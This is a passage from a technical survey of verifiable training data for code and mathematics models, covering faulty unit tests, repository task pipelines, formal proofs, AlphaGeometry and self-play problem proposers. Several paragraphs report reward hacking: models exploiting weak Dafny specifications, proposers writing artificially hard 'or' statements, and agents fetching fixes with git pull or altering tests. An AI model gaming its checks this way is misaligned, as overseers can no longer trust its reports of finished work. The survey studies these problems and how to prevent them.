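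These results are a reason to write better tests and to keep hard problems in the data, for example by allowing extra attempts or setting a quota per difficulty level. They don't justify dropping the check.

### Why reinforcement learning may need stricter tests

Guha et al. and Gureja et al. tested only fine-tuning. There are good reasons to expect a different answer for reinforcement learning.

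In the fine-tuning experiments, a stronger model usually wrote the solutions, and a program that fails one test may still come with pages of sound reasoning that the student can learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the test results determine which ones it is trained to repeat. Suppose a test expects the wrong output, and one program in a group of eight produces that output while the other seven are correct. GRPO gives the wrong program an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. The faulty test would add one bad example to a large fine-tuning dataset, but in reinforcement learning it pushes the model away from correct programs, and can do so again each time the problem is reused (see "What happens to a model trained against a faulty checker").

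Partial credit has a different effect in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, where a relaxed threshold only decides which examples enter the dataset. A reward equal to the share of tests passed gives the model some guidance when no attempt passes them all, but it also reinforces programs that handle only the easy cases. The leap-year function that fails for 1900 would earn 0.75 if it passed the other three tests in a suite of four. DeepCoder avoids this by rewarding only programs that pass every test.

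Du and colleagues found some direct evidence that test quality matters for reinforcement learning. Training on problems selected because their tests separated good solutions from bad ones worked better than training on unselected synthetic problems.

### Rewards from execution traces

Tests look only at a program's output, but an interpreter can also record which line ran at each step and what every variable held. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, use this record, called an execution trace, to teach a model how programs run before training it to write them. Here is another way to count the 1s in a binary number:

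```python
def count_ones(n):
    total = 0
    while n:
        total += n & 1
        n >>= 1
    return total
```

For the input 5, `n` goes from 5 to 2, then 1, then 0, and the function returns 2. The trace can supply questions such as what `n` holds after the second pass through the loop (1), or which line runs once `n` is 0 and the loop ends (`return total`). The interpreter provides the single answer to each question, so no human or model has to write an answer key.

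The reward is

R = 2 × ((1 − α) × R_output + α × R_trace),

where R_output is 1 if the model predicts the final output correctly and 0 otherwise, and R_trace is the share of up to ten trace questions it answers correctly. The team set α to 0.5. A model that gets the output and six of ten trace questions right earns 1.6, and one that misses the output but gets the same six right earns 0.6. With a reward for the output alone, the second model would earn nothing.

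Tang and colleagues had a model write programs of increasing complexity. They removed programs that crashed or ran too long, then kept only examples that a 7-billion-parameter model got right at most three times in ten, which left 119,358. They trained that same model on some of these examples, first by fine-tuning on correct reasoning and then with the trace reward. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward.

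On benchmarks that ask what a program does, the model trained with the trace reward averaged 80.8%, compared with 76.3% for the model rewarded only for predicting inputs and outputs. Nearly all of this difference came from predicting execution paths and variable states, which the trace questions practice directly. On benchmarks that ask for new code, the starting model averaged 51.0%, and reinforcement learning with unit tests alone raised this to 53.9%. Training on input–output prediction before the unit-test stage gave 54.9%, and using trace questions in that first stage gave 57.1%, about 2 points more.

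In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to reasoning in ordinary language. They turn contest problems into word problems and add commands to accepted programs to record intermediate values. These values guide the written reasoning for fine-tuning and supply step-by-step rewards for reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-4B with these rewards raised its average score from 64.2% to 69.0% on four mathematics benchmarks and from 46.9% to 49.3% on three coding benchmarks.

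## Turning software repositories into training tasks

Much professional programming consists of changing existing software. Repository tasks give a model practice at this, whereas contest problems give it little. A repository holds a project's code and its change history, and the project's own tests can serve as the checker. The generator works as an agent, meaning it searches files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, seeing the result of each action.

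### From a bug report to a training example

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, describe a task from moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. In moto, removing a permission that did not exist raised no error, whereas the real service raises a `ResourceNotFoundException`. A user reported this, and a developer fixed it in a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and merge. A pipeline turns such a fix into a task in five steps:

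1. Restore the code to its state just before the fix.
2. Install everything the project needs in a container, an isolated environment that others can copy and run.
3. Run the tests with and without the fix. The fail-to-pass tests, which fail before it and pass after it, show whether an attempt has fixed the bug. The pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, show whether it has broken something else.
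4. Give an agent the report and the old code, but not the fix or its tests, and let it work.
5. Run the tests on the edited code. If all of them pass, keep the record of the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as a training example.

In simplified form, the fail-to-pass test for moto looks like this:

```python
with pytest.raises(ResourceNotFoundException) as error:
    remove_permission("no-such-permission")
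assert error.value.message == "No policy is associated with the given resource."
```

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed this task in all eight attempts. The last line requires an exact error message that isn't in the user's report, so a correct fix with different wording fails. When Zhang and colleagues added a sentence giving the message, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

### Real changes and inserted bugs

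The moto task belongs to SWE-Gym, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python repositories. Old versions of a project often need old versions of other software, and the team had to work out many of these by hand, so they built environments for only 11 repositories.

Most changes to a repository have no matching bug report. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. A model writes the task description from the code change and the failing tests, and also writes tests if the commit has none. A model trained on 400 records from these synthetic tasks scored 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for one trained on 400 records from tasks with real bug reports.

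*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) builds one environment for the current version of a project and then inserts bugs into the code. A language model can add a deliberate mistake to a function, undo an old pull request, or reimplement a function from its description, which sometimes introduces a mistake. A simple program can also make random edits, such as changing an operator or deleting a condition. The pipeline keeps a bug if it breaks at least one test that used to pass.

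Deliberate mistakes broke a test 56% of the time, more often than the other three kinds of edit, but they were the least useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 507 records of fixing them scored 5.7%, compared with 8.6% for random edits and 9.2% for undone pull requests. Random edits are good value because they cost almost nothing to make. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead reverses real bug fixes to train a model that inserts bugs. The bugs from its two versions were judged more realistic in 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

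| Collection | Tasks | Reported cost | SWE-bench Verified, 32B model before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 from 11 repositories | About 200 hours of human work; 6 TB of storage | 7.0% → 20.6% (491 records) |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135, of which 4,578 from 10 repositories used for training | 4 TB for the training tasks | 7.0% → 34.4% (3,321 records) |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 from 128 repositories | $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work; 295 GB | 6.8% → 40.2% (5,016 records) |

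Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from the number of records. A model trained on 500 records from SWE-smith reached 28.2%, less than a percentage point above one trained on 500 from R2E-Gym.

### The larger collections of 2026

Agents now do most of the installation work, and collections have grown as a result. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) offers 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages with ready-made environments, and more than 120,000 others with installation instructions. *SWE-World* (2026) lists about 6,500 tasks for the first SWE-rebench, which may be only part of it. *daVinci-Env* (2026) presents OpenSWE, with 45,300 tasks from 12,800 repositories, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) presents Scale-SWE, with 100,000 tasks. The largest collection is *SWE-Universe* (2026), which started from 33.3 million pull requests,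 selected about a million, and gives two totals, 717,122 environments and 807,693 tasks.

Training on more tasks has not reliably produced better models. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) compares several collections using the same teacher and the same starting model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which already scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Each training set had about 11,000 records.

| Training data | Tasks in the collection | SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning |
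|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | 56.2% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 59.4% |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | 62.0% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 62.4% |
| OpenSWE | 45,300 | 64.6% |
| SWE-rebench | At least 6,500 | 68.8% |
| RepoFactory | 10,159 | 72.2% |

Five of the seven collections made the model worse. The comparison comes from the RepoFactory paper, whose own collection did best, and it gives no error margins. The contrast with 2025 is still plausible. The older 32B model could barely work as an agent, so it could learn a lot from a few hundred good examples. Its successor had already been through its developer's own training, and imitating another model's records could disrupt skills it already had.

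RepoFactory also sets a different kind of task. The agent has to build a whole project from a written specification, and the original project's tests check the result. The median project has 4,200 lines of code in 26 files. A construction agent revises the reference implementation, the specification and the tests for up to 12 rounds to raise a score:

Q = A × C × S.

A is 1 if the reference implementation gets full marks on the tests and the untouched workspace gets none, and 0 otherwise. C measures how closely the parts depend on one another, as the share of ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a chain of calls. S measures the amount of work and equals log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of direct dependencies) − 2, so a 4,200-line project with nine dependencies has an S of about 2.6. Computing Q takes little compute because no model has to attempt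 the task. Without these revisions, the trained model scored 70.9% instead of 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and 41.3% instead of 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, which also asks for whole projects.

### Imitating successes or learning in the environment

The gains in both tables come from rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning, with a stronger model as the teacher. For SWE-smith, 36% of the teacher's 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful attempts per task because repeated examples of easy tasks made the student worse.

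The student also learns to get stuck less often. Pan and colleagues' 32B model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and 23.8% after. Even after training, more than a quarter of the SWE-smith model's records contained a run of at least ten repeated actions, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Training a model on its own successes worked less well. Pan and colleagues had their fine-tuned 32B model attempt the SWE-Gym tasks, then added records of its 868 successful attempts to the teacher's 491 and retrained. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. With a more restrictive agent program that prescribed the stages of the work, two rounds of self-training raised a 7B model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, but a 32B model's only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

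In reinforcement learning, the agent works in the live environment and the tests supply the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way, using a variant of GRPO on 512 SWE-Gym tasks. Training ran for 80 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 10,240 attempts. Over three runs, the average score on SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 57.2% to 60.2%, but the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, did not improve. A model that starts at 57% produces plenty of successes to learn from, unlike Pan and colleagues' model. The environments have to run throughout training, whereas developers can reuse a set of successful records without running the environments again.

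SWE-RL, a 2025 method from Meta, needs no environments because it rewards the model for producing a patch textually similar to the human fix. Any merged pull request can therefore be used, and Yang and colleagues list 11 million training examples for SWE-RL. But similarity is a poor measure of correctness. A patch that copies the human fix except for one reversed condition would score almost full marks, while a correct fix with a different structure would score badly. SWE-RL's 70-billion-parameter model reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues list this as a single-attempt score, but Jain and colleagues list it as the result of using tests to choose the best of 500 candidates. If Jain and colleagues are right, the score is not comparable with the others here.

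### Builds, tests and leaks

Few code changes become usable tasks. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports 2,308 usable tasks from 102,582 candidate pairs of versions before and after a change, or about 2%. Many projects fail to install. In a sample of 500 repositories, RepoFactory's pipeline produced a valid environment for 169 on the first try and for 347 when an agent could make up to three repairs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar improvement in the share of successful builds, from 16.5% to 57.2%. It also warns that a pipeline that checks only whether the test command finished without an error may accept environments in which the intended tests never ran.

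Some tests give different results on identical code or need a network connection, so Zhang and colleagues removed tasks that depended on them. Unclear task descriptions were a bigger problem. The usual check confirms that the human fix passes, but not that other correct fixes would. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models examine each requirement in the fail-to-pass tests. If a requirement looked unfair, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report, and the team ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements and agreed that 33 were not specified by the bug report or the code.

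The rate was 74% among training tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts, and 20% among those it sometimes solved. As with the unsolved statements in Goedel-Pset-v1, the tasks that were never solved were more often faulty than hard.

Dropping the unsolved tasks hardly helps, because the model learns almost nothing from them under GRPO. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do more damage, and they supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that had any effect on training. One such task was to add a warning for programmers who use an outdated feature of the pandas library, and its test required the exact wording of the original warning. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed, so training favored knowing that sentence over fixing the problem.

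Training on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty gave scores of 62.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original tasks. Removing only the tasks that were never solved gave no average gain over the original set. These results come from one small model, with three runs per set. Scores from the audited and original runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run beat every original run on the average of the two benchmarks. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Repository tests also accept many wrong patches (see "How answer checkers and unit tests go wrong").

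An agent can sometimes find the answer instead of working it out. A repository's history may contain the later fix, and the command `git pull` can download it. Zhang and colleagues cut off each history at the starting version, while OpenSWE discards any record that contains `git pull`. Even after the audit, 53 of 1,087 tasks carried a warning that the bug report contained the full solution or that the tests seemed unrelated to it. In SWE-smith, the failing tests stay in the repository, where the agent can run them. An agent with write access may also alter tests (see "What happens to a model trained against a faulty checker").

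A smaller leak can change what the model learns. When Yang and colleagues used a failing test as the task description, the teacher solved more tasks. But the student trained on these descriptions tried to reproduce the bug on only 127 of 500 benchmark problems, compared with 379 when trained on ordinary descriptions.

Storage was an early obstacle because SWE-Gym has a separate container image for every task. SWE-smith's tasks share one environment per repository, and Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks would need 50 to 150 TB with one image per task, compared with 295 GB in SWE-smith. *SWE-Next* reuses an environment for changes made in the same quarter. Training still takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs on the original or audited tasks each took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, for a model with only 9 billion parameters.

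### Where the repository benchmarks stand

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the strongest models. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in its own evaluations in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues recount that an OpenAI audit had found that most of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject valid solutions, although people had screened the benchmark for this fault.

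Models have more room to improve on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 5 scores 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.6%. But OpenAI estimated in July that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and a cleaned second version appeared in October. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.3% on NL2Repo-Bench.

### Proofs instead of tests

A formal proof also covers the inputs that tests miss. For example, a function that averages two 32-bit numbers by computing (a + b) / 2 passes any test with small numbers, but fails when the sum exceeds 4,294,967,295, the largest value that fits in 32 bits. No prover can show that this function always works, and a good one can prove that it sometimes fails. Verified code is therefore an attractive source of training data, if the specification is right.

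A specification can be as weak as a test suite. For example, one that requires only that a function's output be sorted accepts a function that always returns an empty list. Tan used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan filtered out tasks that could be exploited this way and let the model revise its work using the verifier's feedback, the rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a more credible gain.

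Goedel-Code-Prover (2026) is a model trained to break a claim about a program into lemmas that Lean's kernel can check. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that it proved 54.0% of the programs correct on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, while general reasoning models proved at most 23.6%. People had checked the programs beforehand, so these scores measure only the ability to prove them correct. Sosso and colleagues also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. General-purpose agents with Lean tools wrote and proved programs for up to 92.3% of the problems with sound specifications, so the benchmark is close to saturated.

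In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues described a source of harder tasks in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. Their pipeline, AEGIS, has an agent solve problems from the practice site LeetCode in Rust, a language common in systems software. A tool called Aeneas translates each program into Lean, and the pipeline checks that both versions give the same outputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed every stage. Another agent then writes claims about the translated program, some of them deliberately false, and a prover that cannot change the claims tries to prove or refute each one. Because the translation keeps details such as overflow and failed array lookups, the proofs must account for them.

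The team's prover, EasyProver, runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 without additional training. It proved 669 of PutnamBench's 672 problems and settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, another collection of verified programs. It also proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled AEGIS statements, each within 30 minutes. Ganguly and colleagues propose using these tasks to provide rewards for reinforcement learning but have not trained a model on them.

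These programs are short solutions to practice problems, despite the paper's title. Tan built a benchmark from a real project, a Rust cryptography library that people were already verifying in Lean. His preliminary results on it were weak.

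## Making new problems when the human supply runs short

A checker can grade any number of attempts, but a model also needs problems it can learn from. As it improves, it masters more of the problems that people have written, and those it still fails may be much too hard for it. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) measured this on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements, using the proof assistant Isabelle. After solving 11.4% of the collection, the prover wrote 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining statements. Isabelle accepted 131 of them, so almost all of that computation produced nothing the prover could learn from.

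Developers can create variants of existing problems, as they did for several Lean corpora and for AlphaProof's test-time training. They can also derive problems from solutions, or train a model to propose problems of useful difficulty.

### AlphaGeometry: theorems from random diagrams

Few human proofs in geometry exist in a form that a computer can check, because they are unusually hard to translate. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, avoided the need for them. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, learned from theorems that a program had made in four steps:

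1. **Draw.** The program builds a random diagram one object at a time, for example by adding the midpoint of a segment. Building it this way prevents contradictory premises.
2. **Deduce.** A symbolic engine, which has no learned parts, applies geometric rules and solves linear equations for angles, ratios and distances until it finds no new facts.
3. **Trace back.** For each fact, the program finds the premises and deductions that lead to it. These form a theorem and its proof.
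4. **Separate.** Some points appear in the proof but are not needed to state the theorem. The program moves their construction from the premises to the proof.

Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC and a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It also contains D, where BH meets AC, and E, where CH meets AB. The engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC. Stating this theorem requires only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E. The right angles at these points mean that A, D, H and E lie on one circle and B, C, D and E on another, and comparing angles in the two circles gives the result. The problem in the training example therefore includes only A, B, C and H, and the proof begins by constructing D and E.

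Choosing such auxiliary points is the hard part of many geometry proofs, because there are infinitely many candidates and the engine reasons only about points already in the diagram. The fourth step gives the model examples of good choices without anyone having to solve a problem.

The team sampled nearly a billion sets of premises, using 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, it had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed auxiliary points. It trained a small language model with 151 million parameters on the full set, then on the 9 million. To solve a new problem, the engine first deduces all it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again.

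The test set had 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which appeared in the synthetic data.

| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
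| AlphaGeometry, without the final training on those proofs | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry, with 20% of the training data | 21 |

With the language model, the engine could solve 11 more problems than it could alone. Training on proofs without auxiliary points also helped the model, probably because it learned from them what the engine could do unaided.

### What changed in AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to make about 300 million theorems. The random diagrams were up to twice as large as before, the longest proofs had about ten times as many steps, and half of the examples needed auxiliary points, up from 9%. The new data also included theorems about moving points, such as "when X moves along this line, Z moves along a fixed circle".

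Larger diagrams required a faster way to remove unnecessary points. The first system tried leaving out every subset of the auxiliary points, which for 20 points means about a million checks. The second goes through the points one at a time and discards each one the proof doesn't need, which takes only 20 checks. The engine also became more than 300 times faster.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for its predecessor. The new data explains only part of the gain, because the team also widened the formal language, replaced the language model and improved the search. With the old search method, the new system solved 38. One of its models matched the first system's 27 after training on only 200 million tokens, a small part of the data.

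The method is hard to carry over to other fields. According to Trinh and colleagues, it needs definitions that a computer can work with, a way to sample random premises, a strong deduction engine and a way to trace the engine's conclusions back to the premises. They note that combinatorics still lacks much of this. Even AlphaGeometry2 cannot express inequalities.

### Puzzles that come with their own checkers

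Making puzzles requires less, because a short program can often compute or check the answer. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write such programs, which they call environments. Each one produces random puzzles at five levels of difficulty, phrases them as questions and checks the answers. One environment asks for the cheapest path through a grid of numbers from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

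```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

Always moving to the smaller neighbor gives a total of 25, but the lowest possible total is 24. The checker finds this by computing the lowest total for reaching each square in turn, which is easy in code but laborious in written reasoning. Running the program again gives a new grid and its answer, and a higher difficulty setting gives a larger grid.

The team asked for eight environments on each of about 100 topics. A language model reviewed the code and the questions, and Claude then attempted the puzzles. The team kept an environment only if Claude's pass rate fell clearly as the difficulty setting rose, which removed those that were trivial or impossible at every level. The remaining 418 environments supplied 16,000 training puzzles.

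Reinforcement learning on these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. The puzzles' similarity to the benchmark may have contributed to the gain, because the team chose some topics by showing a model one problem from each part of BIG-Bench Hard. Scores also rose on two mathematics tests, from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. Similarity is a less likely explanation for these gains because none of the environments was written for those tests.

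### Rewarding a model for proposing useful problems

A fixed set of environments still limits what a model can practice. Other projects train a proposer, a model that writes new problems for the generator to attempt. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai applied this idea to programming puzzles in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022). Each puzzle is a short program that returns `True` when given a correct answer, so any attempt can be checked by running the program on it.

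Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For example, it might propose this function with the input 15:

```python
def f(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(n ** 2))
```

Suppose a program squares a number and adds the digits of the result. Given 15, it returns 9, because 15² is 225. One type of task gives the model the program and the input and asks for the output. Another gives the program and the output and asks for an input. Here both 15 and 3 are correct, and the checker accepts either because it runs the program on the proposed input. In the third type, the model sees a description and some input–output pairs and has to write a program, which the checker tests on other pairs. The correct outputs always come from running code,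 so the model never has to supply the answers used for checking.

The model attempts each proposed task several times. If s is the share of successful attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

A task gets no reward if the model solves it on every attempt or on none. Otherwise, the reward rises as the share of successful attempts falls, but the model is likely to fail every attempt at a very hard task, which then gets no reward. If a task's true pass rate is p and the model makes n independent attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest at a pass rate of about 26%. With 32 attempts, it is highest at about 11%, because the model is more likely to solve a hard task at least once.

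Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although every training task was about code. The best similar model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6%. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

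The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human text and code. The coding model also started from an unusually low score. Self-training raised it from 54.0% to 72.6% on MATH-500, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model with ordinary post-training, scores 76.4%. Ordinary post-training may therefore have brought out some of the same ability.

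### Conjectures in Lean

Formal statements suit this approach because the proof assistant can check any attempted proof of a new conjecture. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) describes Minimo, which learns to propose and prove conjectures from scratch. Dong and Ma instead started from a trained prover. Their model reads a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, then writes a related conjecture. For instance, given that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it proposed that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.

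The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The proposer then trains on conjectures that meet three conditions:

- Lean accepts between one and eight of the 32 proofs, a pass rate of at most 25%.
- An accepted proof uses the lemma, which keeps the conjecture close to the original theorem.
- The shortest proof is not too short for the length of the statement. The 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratio are dropped, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated.

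The remaining conjectures are weighted so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook. Without this weighting, the proposer could get its reward by repeating one kind of conjecture.

After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, by another team's prover trained with expert iteration. The two provers started from different models, but the self-play system also improved faster than expert iteration from the same starting point. Of 20 unproved statements the researchers examined, 13 were unprovable, so they estimate that even a perfect prover could solve only 39% to 69% of the collection.

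The conjectures also helped on problems outside LeanWorkbook. Adding their proofs to the final training set raised scores on miniF2F and another benchmark by 2 to 3 points over training only on proofs of LeanWorkbook statements.

### Training the proposer alongside the generator

Mathematics problems in ordinary language need a reference answer, which the model proposing the problem usually has to write. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the proposer, to write such problems and another, the generator, to solve them. The proposer receives a summary of the generator's recent weaknesses and of its own rejected problems, then writes a new problem with a solution and an answer. A check removes problems that are malformed, duplicated or have inconsistent answers, and the generator attempts the rest.

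The proposer's reward is the product of three scores, for the quality of the problem, the reliability of its answer and how much the generator can learn from it. The third score is highest when some attempts succeed and others fail. Because the scores are multiplied, the proposer gets little reward for a problem of ideal difficulty if its answer is unreliable.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average on eight mathematics benchmarks |
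|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| R-Zero, an earlier self-play method | 73.6% |
| SynCo with a frozen proposer | 75.9% |
| SynCo | 78.7% |

More than half of the gain came without training the proposer. Training it added another 2.9 points, but 1.7 of these came from four additional correct answers on two AIME exams, each of which counts as much in the average as a benchmark with hundreds of problems. It is plausible that training the proposer helps, but the evidence is a small difference.

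### Proposers that exploit their reward

Difficult problems are not always instructive. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that proposers rewarded only for difficulty eventually learn to write artificially complicated problems. They used 3,323 statements from Goedel-Pset-v1, and for each unsolved statement, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. A fixed copy of the model scored each new statement for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was this score multiplied by a reward similar to the one in *Absolute Zero*.

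When the team removed this score, more than 80% of the proposed statements ended up with conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", and the statements were much longer. They were hard enough to earn a reward but did little to help the prover with its targets. With the score in place, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that in the original statements.

The team estimated that the full method would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than reinforcement learning without invented problems. After 200 rounds, a prover with 7 billion parameters had solved more targets than one with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The smaller prover made far more attempts. Its training used 6.3 million, including those at invented problems, or about 1,900 per target.

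The remedy also depends on human judgment, because the team wrote the scoring instructions after checking the proposed problems for flaws during a long trial run. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure usefulness more directly. It rewards a conjecture if training on it would change the prover in a similar direction to training on a verified proof of a related theorem.

### More problems or more kinds of problems

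Proposers can also stay too close to their examples. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures in *STP* tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in code. They counted only 1.8% of KodCode's tasks as original, meaning that each task's similarity to every task in a reference set was below a fixed threshold.

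To get more variety, they broke 1,710 human-written contest problems into components, had a model combine these in new ways, and wrote a problem around each combination. This raised the share of original tasks to 28.9%. A short training run on tasks from regions that only their dataset covered raised a model's LiveCodeBench score from 16.2% to 20.3%, compared with 17.9% for tasks from regions that only KodCode covered. Their tasks were also harder, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

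He et al. isolated the effect of variety better by keeping the total number of puzzles fixed and changing the number of environments that produced them. More environments gave substantially better results. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of its data. Together, these results suggest that generating more examples of the same kinds soon brings little benefit.

### Wrong reference answers and majority votes

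A wrong reference answer does the same damage in training as a faulty unit test. Zheng and colleagues ran their pipeline on 300 LiveCodeBench problems that had trusted tests. It accepted its own solutions to 160 of them, and about 9% of the accepted solutions failed those tests.

When there is no program to compute a problem's answer, developers often use a model's most common answer across many attempts. *MathSmith* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) took the most frequent of 32 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B as the reference for its practice problems. It also rewarded its proposer for problems that led this model to reason at length and on which more than half of the model's answers agreed. Requiring agreement helps exclude ambiguous problems, but the most common answer can still be wrong.

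Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts at a problem and the right answer in 30%. The vote will usually select the wrong answer, and more attempts make this more likely. Reinforcement learning would then make the mistake more common, so the next vote would be more lopsided. The proposer would also get a false signal, because the problem would appear to have a 60% pass rate and clear agreement on the answer.

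Majority voting helps when the most common answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. A second model can catch some errors, but not those that both models make. *Propose, Solve, Verify* avoids voting by having the proposer write programming problems with formal specifications, which a verifier can check each solution against.

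## How much ability the loop adds

Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Expert iteration has brought smaller gains, about 6 points in eight rounds for Polu and colleagues' Lean prover and 12 points in five rounds for DeepSeek-Prover. These figures do not show whether the models learned to solve new problems or became more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

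### Where the gains flatten

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used GRPO to train a public model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 problems from the public Omni-MATH benchmark, then tested it on 821 other problems from the benchmark and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
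|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps brought 15 of the 18 points gained on the held-out problems and 40 of the 42 gained on MATH-500. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out problems. The choice of algorithm mattered little. Held-out pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% across the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tried.

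*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes this flattening with an S-shaped curve:

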